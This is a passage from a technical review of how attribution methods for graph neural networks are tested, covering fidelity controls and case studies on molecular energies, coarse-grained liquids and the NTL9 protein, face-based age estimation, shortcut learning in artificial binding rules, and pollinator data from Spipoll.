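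Sahoo and Mishra provide an example with node features. Their method, GRAFT, averages the absolute Integrated Gradients scores of ten varied nodes from each class and keeps the 20 highest-scoring features. They compare it with a list of the features that are most common in each class, which requires no access to the network, and with random features. Their Fid− is the accuracy that remains, so higher is better:

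| Dataset and network | GRAFT | Most common features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 0.793 | 0.773 | 0.153 |
| PubMed, GraphSAGE | 0.806 | 0.683 | 0.344 |
| Coauthor-CS, GraphSAGE | 0.903 | 0.924 | 0.068 |
| Computers, GraphSAGE | 0.541 | 0.459 | 0.124 |
| Squirrel, GAT | 0.351 | 0.311 | 0.202 |

The list of common features nearly matches GRAFT's fidelity score on Cora, a citation network, and beats it on Coauthor-CS, a co-authorship network. The high score isn't an error, since the trained network may well depend on those features. But the list was made without using the trained network, so a high score can't show that a method reflects what the network does. Sahoo and Mishra draw the same conclusion and consider fidelity a measure of whether the data contain features that distinguish the classes.

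Random edges are a more basic control. Guo and colleagues used gradients to choose the most important 10% of edges around each node and compared their fidelity with that of random edges. They tested eight models on eight datasets. The average advantage in fidelity, multiplied by 100, was 31 for the pretrained model GFT, 27 for GraphSAGE, 24 for the pretrained model GIT, and 14 or less for the other five. On one citation network, the GAT's advantage was only 3.4.

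Guo and colleagues conclude that only a few models have reliable explanations. But they used the same attribution method for every model, so the differences may come from how much each model uses the edges. If a model classifies a paper almost entirely from the paper's text, removing citations hardly changes the output, so no ranking of edges can do much better than a random one.

Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, report a related finding from GInX-Eval that several popular explanation methods rank edges no better than chance, despite high AUROC against known motifs. They distinguish plausibility, which is agreement with a known motif, from faithfulness to the network's own computation. In their networks, each prediction is exactly a sum of node contributions, and they regard these contributions as a faithful explanation by construction. But the weights in that sum depend on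 the whole input, so deleting one node also changes the contributions of others, and the output may not fall by the deleted node's contribution.

Fidelity also can't show what determines the label outside the network. In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) propose testing this by training a new network with a penalty that discourages it from using nodes outside the explanation, then measuring how much its accuracy improves on unfamiliar graphs, such as larger molecules. With the correct motifs as explanations, a GAT improved in every setting they tabulate, by up to 10.6%.

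Their score is higher for explanations that match the true cause of the label, so a faithful explanation of a network that relies on a shortcut scores lower, as it does on the benchmarks with known motifs. The score also depends on how Zhang and colleagues process the explanations. They reduce each method's output to one typical connected pattern and mark every match as important. On graphs with triangle motifs, this pattern was often a path of three nodes, which matches almost everywhere. That left no nodes to penalise, and many of the eight explanation methods scored exactly zero.

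## Case studies in chemistry, physics, ecology and age estimation

Scientists who use attribution usually want to know whether the network has learned the chemistry or ecology they already know, and whether it can point them to something new. A deletion test can't tell them this, and they mostly judge the attribution scores by comparing them with established knowledge.

A match between attribution scores and domain knowledge supports both the claim that the network relies on sensible features and the claim that the attribution method reports them correctly. A mismatch doesn't show which claim is wrong. A match can also come from a constraint built into the network, or from the researchers' choice of which examples to show. Testing the network separately from the method requires a check that doesn't use the scores, such as a simulation, an altered input or a look at the network's architecture.

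### Bond strengths in small molecules

Letzgus and colleagues explained SchNet, a graph network that here uses the positions of a molecule's atoms to predict the energy needed to pull the molecule apart into separate atoms. They scored walks with GNN-LRP and added up the scores for each atom and each bond. Chemists expect most of this energy to belong to the bonds, and more of it to double bonds than to single ones.

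The first network learned the energies themselves, so its reference value was zero. In paracetamol, a large part of the score went to the atoms, and bonds of different strength got similar scores. The second network's reference value was the mean energy per atom in molecules with only single bonds. Its scores were large for the double bond and the aromatic ring and small for the single bonds. Across 100 random molecules from QM9, a dataset of small organic molecules, both networks gave higher average scores to bonds of higher order. The first network had therefore learned the pattern too, but the atoms' scores made it hard to see.

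The small scores for single bonds are partly a result of the choice of reference. The reference comes from molecules with only single bonds, so the scores of a typical molecule of that kind must add up to roughly zero. The set-up does not force the extra energy of other molecules onto their double bonds, so that part of the result is real agreement with chemistry.

Letzgus and colleagues then lengthened a carbon–oxygen bond in one molecule by 0.4 ångström. The scores around that bond fell sharply in the second network, with some turning negative, while those in the first network hardly changed. This is a stronger test than the comparison with bond orders, because the researchers made the change themselves and knew where it was.

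The test still compares two trained models. Their predicted energy changes for the stretched bond differed by about 1 electronvolt, some 60 times their mean error on ordinary molecules, so at least one model must be wrong by half an electronvolt or more. Letzgus and colleagues check only that both predictions move in the right direction. A quantum-chemical calculation would show which model is closer to the true value. Because the models differ, the clearer scores may be partly due to the retraining as well as the reference value. Isolating the effect of the reference value would require explaining a single network against both values, as their restructuring method does for networks with suitable last layers.

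The paper argues that scores should be in the same unit as the output, yet its chart of average energy per bond type uses arbitrary units. A chemist can therefore check the order of the bond types against a table of bond energies, but not the values themselves.

Comparing attributions with numerical values would be a harder test. *Machine Learning Force Field for Optimization of Isolated and Supported Transition Metal* examines whether the energies that a graph network assigns to single atoms could be a "mathematical artifact", because training constrains only their sum. The study uses the energy curves from pulling a corner, edge or face atom away from four palladium clusters to derive how strongly the cluster held that atom. If the network's atomic energies have a physical meaning, they should be related to the strength of this binding.

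### Liquids and a protein made of beads

Simulations of large molecular systems run faster when one bead stands for several atoms. The energy of such a coarse-grained model is harder to write down, because the missing atoms still affect how the beads interact. In *Peering inside the black box by learning the relevance of many-body functions*, Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues (2025) trained graph networks to predict this energy for liquid methane and liquid water, with one bead per molecule. For each liquid they trained two architectures, PaiNN and SO3Net, which both track directions as well as distances but at different levels of detail. In simulations, all four networks reproduced the distribution of distances between pairs of molecules.

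Bonneau and colleagues summed the GNN-LRP scores of all walks that involve the same two beads, and did the same for groups of three. A negative sum lowers the energy and so stabilises the arrangement. The two-body scores rise steeply when two beads come very close, as they should for molecules that can't overlap. For water, they dip below zero at the distance where neighbouring molecules usually sit. They fall to zero at the cutoff, the distance beyond which the network doesn't connect beads, but a cutoff function in the architecture enforces this, so it isn't evidence that the network has learned any physics.

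The three-body scores are close to zero for methane and clearly nonzero for water. In water, the strongest stabilising scores belong to triplets with a largest angle of about 50 to 60 degrees, where a molecule sits in a gap in the tetrahedral hydrogen-bond structure. Both architectures gave this result, so it is unlikely to be specific to one network, but GNN-LRP could still have introduced the same error in both.

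Bonneau and colleagues did test the conclusion independently in another experiment, using a classical model with only two-body terms and no neural network or attribution. The model reproduced the structure of methane but not the distribution of angles in water. Three-body terms are therefore necessary for water but not for methane, as the scores had indicated.

The scores also revealed a possible fault. In the PaiNN model of methane, a few triplets with a shortest side of 3.15 ångströms had stabilising scores, although repulsion should dominate at that distance. The simulations had not revealed this. The SO3Net model had no such scores, and the training data contained very few such triplets, so the fault probably lies in the PaiNN network. Retraining PaiNN on more of these triplets would test this directly, because the stabilising scores should then disappear.

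The 2024 preprint, *Peering inside the black box*, treats the sum of the scores for a group of beads as that group's energy contribution. But the published version gives the scores no energy unit, because the networks use a smooth activation function for which the scores don't add up to the total energy. Readers can therefore compare scores within a model, but can't read a score of −2 as 2 units of energy.

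The third system is NTL9, a protein fragment of 39 amino acids that folds into a helix and a sheet of three strands. Each amino acid is modelled as one bead. NTL9 can fold along two pathways. In the intermediate state of the first, the scores for the contacts between strands 1 and 2 were less stabilising than in the folded protein, while the scores for strands 1 and 3 and for the helix were nearly unchanged. In the second, only the contacts between strands 1 and 2 had scores like those in the folded state. The simulated structures confirm that strands 1 and 2 are not properly joined on the first pathway. Other groups had found the same two pathways in earlier simulations.

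This is a fairly easy test, since two beads beyond the cutoff can't have a direct two-body score and a sheet that has separated will lose part of its scores in any case. But Bonneau and colleagues show that the scores differ from a plain map of which beads are close together. For example, the scores mark the contact between valine 3 and glutamate 38 as destabilising even though it exists in the folded protein. Martini 3, an established coarse-grained model, also classifies the interaction between these two side chains as repulsive.

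The researchers also replaced single amino acids in the trained model. Changing the water-repelling isoleucine at position 4 to the polar asparagine made its contacts with water-repelling neighbours less stabilising. Changing leucine 30 to the larger phenylalanine weakened the whole helix. Laboratory experiments had already shown that both positions matter for the folded protein's stability, but the researchers chose these positions because the scores and the experiments agreed on them. A stricter test would compare the changes in the scores with the measured changes in stability for every mutation that experimenters have measured, including those with little effect.

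### From scores to stable simulations

Esders, Schnake and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Atomic Interactions in Molecules as Learned by Neural Networks*, wrote down four expectations from chemistry and measured how far SchNet and PaiNN meet them:

- The strength of an interaction depends on the types of atom and on the property that the network predicts.
- Properties that belong to the molecule as a whole need a longer interaction range than properties that add up over its parts.
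- Interactions weaken with distance according to a power law.
- The interaction between two atoms depends on the atoms around them.

All the measurements come from GNN-LRP scores. Some results agreed with expectations, but in a small peptide the strength of the interactions did not fall off with the sixth power of the distance, as a common type of attraction between molecules does.

They then linked these measurements to the stability of simulations, which doesn't depend on attribution. Networks that departed too far from the expectations produced unstable simulations, in some cases despite very accurate energies and forces. The scores can therefore help detect instability that the test error doesn't reveal. The link may come partly from the architecture, since PaiNN's handling of directions makes its simulations more stable than SchNet's and could also bring its scores closer to the expectations.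 Comparing several networks of the same architecture would show whether the scores predict stability independently of architecture.

### Ages from photographs of faces

Letzgus and colleagues also trained an image network to estimate age from about 20,000 photographs of faces. They restructured its last layers for reference values of 10, 40 and 80 years and explained the predictions for three people aged 1, 50 and 96. For comparison, they trained a classifier to decide whether a person is over 50.

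Every part of the 96-year-old's face raised the prediction relative to 10 years, but relative to 80 years, mainly the area around the eyes did. The classifier only separates ages at 50, so its explanation can't show why someone looks 96 rather than 80. The comparison is between two separately trained networks, but any classifier with that boundary would have this limitation.

For the 50-year-old, the scores relative to 40 were faint everywhere. Letzgus and colleagues conclude that this face has no features unusual for its age group. By completeness, though, the scores must add up to roughly the predicted age minus 40. If the network predicted 50, the scores total about ten years and are faint because that total is spread over many pixels. If it predicted 40, they could be faint because there is little to explain. Readers need to see the predicted age to know which explanation is right.

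When the infant's age estimate was explained relative to a reference age of 10 years, the eyes mattered most, but at higher reference ages the hat became more important. Letzgus and colleagues suggest that the network may have treated the hat as white hair and raised its estimate. Changing the hat's colour in the photograph and running the network again would be an easy way to test this.

The method itself could also have produced the effect. The version of flooding used for predictions below the reference value treats positive and negative output weights differently to bring out patterns linked to higher ages. All three explanations for the infant use this version, and the formula removes more from the activations as the reference rises.

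The three photographs show how a reference value affects an explanation, which was the purpose of the example. They are weak evidence about how the network estimates age in general, because there are only three, the researchers picked them, and no correct attribution exists for any of the faces.

### Accurate networks that use the wrong evidence

Attribution is most convincing when it reveals a fault that can be confirmed by other means. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that differently bonded atoms in a molecule had identical attribution scores, then inspected the network's architecture and found the cause. The network did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs, so all atoms of the same type with the same number of bonds of each type contributed identically. The flaw exists in the architecture regardless of the scores, which means the scores were clearly right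 in this case.

McCloskey and colleagues looked for faults in the training data. They made up 16 rules for when a molecule "binds" to a protein, such as "contains a fluoride and a carbonyl", and trained two types of graph network on each. The networks' predictions were almost perfect, but the scores from Integrated Gradients often missed the atoms named in the rule:

| Rule | Graph convolution, prediction AUROC | Graph convolution, attribution AUROC | MPNN, prediction AUROC | MPNN, attribution AUROC |
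|---|---|---|---|---|
| naphthalene | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| naphthalene and no primary amine | 0.999 | 0.89 | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 | 0.77 | 1.0 | 0.61 |
| primary amine, ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

Either the attribution method was at fault or the networks had learned something other than the rule. To find out which, the researchers altered atoms that had high scores but were not part of the rule. One molecule with an amine, an ether and a phenyl group had misplaced scores on some ring atoms. They changed those atoms and inserted a carbon between them and the amine. The new molecule still satisfied the rule, but the network's predicted probability of binding fell from 0.97 to 0.20. In another molecule, under a different rule, changing a double bond to a single bond lowered the predicted probability from 0.97 to 0.018.

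They found at least one such molecule for every rule without a high attribution AUROC. The networks' mistakes don't depend on Integrated Gradients, so this is a real check. But it doesn't show how much the scores helped in the search, which would require knowing how often alterations at randomly chosen atoms fool the same networks.

The published version, *Using attribution to decode binding mechanism in neural network models for chemistry* (2019), presents this as a test that chemists can apply to their own hypotheses. They write down a supposed binding rule, relabel their molecules to match it, train a network on the new labels and check whether the attribution scores recover the rule. McCloskey and colleagues tried this on molecules from a standard benchmark for the protein ADRB2, using a rule that required a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain attached to a charged nitrogen. The network's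 predictions had an AUROC of 1.0, but its attributions had an AUROC of 0.11, far worse than chance, and consistently highlighted only the charged nitrogen. The network still gave a probability of 0.995 to a molecule altered to break the rule.

The experiment shows that the network can't learn the full rule from this collection of molecules, because the charged nitrogen alone nearly always gives the right answer. Adding molecules that have the nitrogen without the ring would remove the shortcut. Because the labels were artificial, the experiment doesn't show that networks trained on real ADRB2 measurements also rely on the nitrogen alone.

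### Scores for real binding data

With real measurements, there is no known rule to compare attributions with. According to *A Small Step Toward Generalizability*, several studies found that networks meant to judge how a molecule fits into a protein often separate binders from non-binders by the molecule alone. One can detect this shortcut without attribution by withholding the protein from the network. If the predictions stay as good, the network wasn't using the protein.

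*Explainability Methods from Machine Learning Detect Important Drugs’ Atoms in Drug-Target Interactions* applied four attribution methods to networks that predict how drugs interact with two families of proteins. The methods often picked overlapping sets of atoms, and these atoms tended to touch the protein. All four methods use the network's gradients, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods would be. Contact with the protein is better evidence, but only if the drug's other atoms touch the protein less often, since many atoms of a molecule in a tight pocket touch the protein.

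Pairs of similar compounds with different measured activity give a firmer standard for judging explanations, as do the benchmarks with known amounts. For two example compounds in *Explaining compound activity predictions with a substructure-aware loss for graph neural networks*, Integrated Gradients got the direction of the change wrong on an ordinarily trained network. It got the direction right on a network trained with an extra loss term that makes the network focus on the parts where two compounds differ. As with SchNet, the better explanation therefore describes a different network from the original.

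Researchers can at least avoid choosing flattering examples. In *Meaningful machine learning models and machine-learned pharmacophores from fragment screening campaigns* (2022), chemists marked the parts of small molecules they considered responsible for binding before anyone had built the models, so nobody could adjust the annotations to fit the attribution scores. The study then compared the scores with these annotations and with the positions of the atoms in the binding site. The models found the important regions for a wide range of proteins, although agreement with experts still doesn't show how much of the result is due to the network and how much to the attribution method.

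### Plants, insects and the people who photograph them

Anakok and colleagues used data from Spipoll, a French programme in which volunteers spend 20 minutes photographing the insects that visit a flowering plant. The data cover 26,267 sessions, 83 plant genera and 306 groups of insects. They trained a graph neural network to predict which insects to expect in each session, and explained its predicted connectivity, the average probability that a plant and an insect interact. The input features were the plant's genus, the date, the land use within one kilometre, and the difference between the day's temperature and the local average for 1950 to 2010.

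One ecology study trained 30 networks and scored each feature separately for each plant genus. It ranked the scores using Integrated Gradients and used the averaged gradient to determine the direction of each effect. Of the 100 highest-ranked scores, 58 were for plant identity and 28 for temperature. Warmer days were associated with higher connectivity and later years with lower connectivity, which resembles an earlier finding that some wild bees benefit from warming while bees as a whole decline.

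The ranking also depended on the volunteers' experience. Experienced observers record more insects, so Anakok and colleagues trained a second set of networks with a penalty for using information about experience. In these networks, temperature accounted for 42 of the top 100 scores and plant identity for 44, and the effect of urban green areas changed from positive to negative. Even a perfect attribution method would have reported both results, because each describes a different network. Which result is true of pollinators has to be determined from the data.

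Anakok and colleagues also tested the methods on simulated data in which they had set the effects themselves. In the table, AUROC measures how well the size of the scores separates real effects from noise, and the other columns give the share of positive and negative effects with the right sign:

| Simulation | Integrated Gradients, AUROC | Integrated Gradients, signs (+ / −) | Gradient, AUROC | Gradient, signs (+ / −) |
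|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple network, one effect per feature | 1.00 | 100% / 0% | 0.88 | 100% / 100% |
| Spipoll-like sampling, one effect per feature | 0.80 | 70% / 36% | 0.16 | 73% / 67% |
| the same, effects differ among 83 plants | 0.55 | 62% / 37% | 0.53 | 70% / 70% |
| the same, with more noise features | 0.50 | 61% / 39% | 0.45 | 65% / 75% |

The zero in the first row comes from averaging, and a better network wouldn't change it. Suppose a feature takes the values −1 and 1 equally often, and raising it by one unit lowers the output by one. Against a baseline of zero, the two values contribute 1 and −1, which average to zero. A feature that raises the output contributes −1 and 1, with the same average. In a nonlinear network a small remainder is left, but it is the same for both features, so its sign doesn't indicate the direction of the effect.

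In the real data, the typical Integrated Gradients score for temperature was negative for the shrub *Viburnum*, while the gradient was positive in all 30 networks. Both can be right, because the positive gradient means that warmer days would raise the predicted connectivity, and the negative score probably means that the *Viburnum* sessions took place on days colder than the baseline.

The last two rows of the table are the closest to the real data, and in both the ranking by Integrated Gradients was at or near chance. The researchers reduced the noise in the real analysis by keeping only 17 of the 44 land-use categories, and they advise extensive caution in reading the results. The directions of the effects call for caution too. For each of the top-ranked land-use and temperature scores they list, the gradient had the same sign in all 30 networks. But in the two closest simulations, between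 a quarter and a third of the gradient's signs were wrong, so networks trained on the same data may agree on a wrong sign. The evaluation of the simulations also left out the scores for plant identity, so it doesn't test the study's main result, that the plant's genus matters more than its surroundings.
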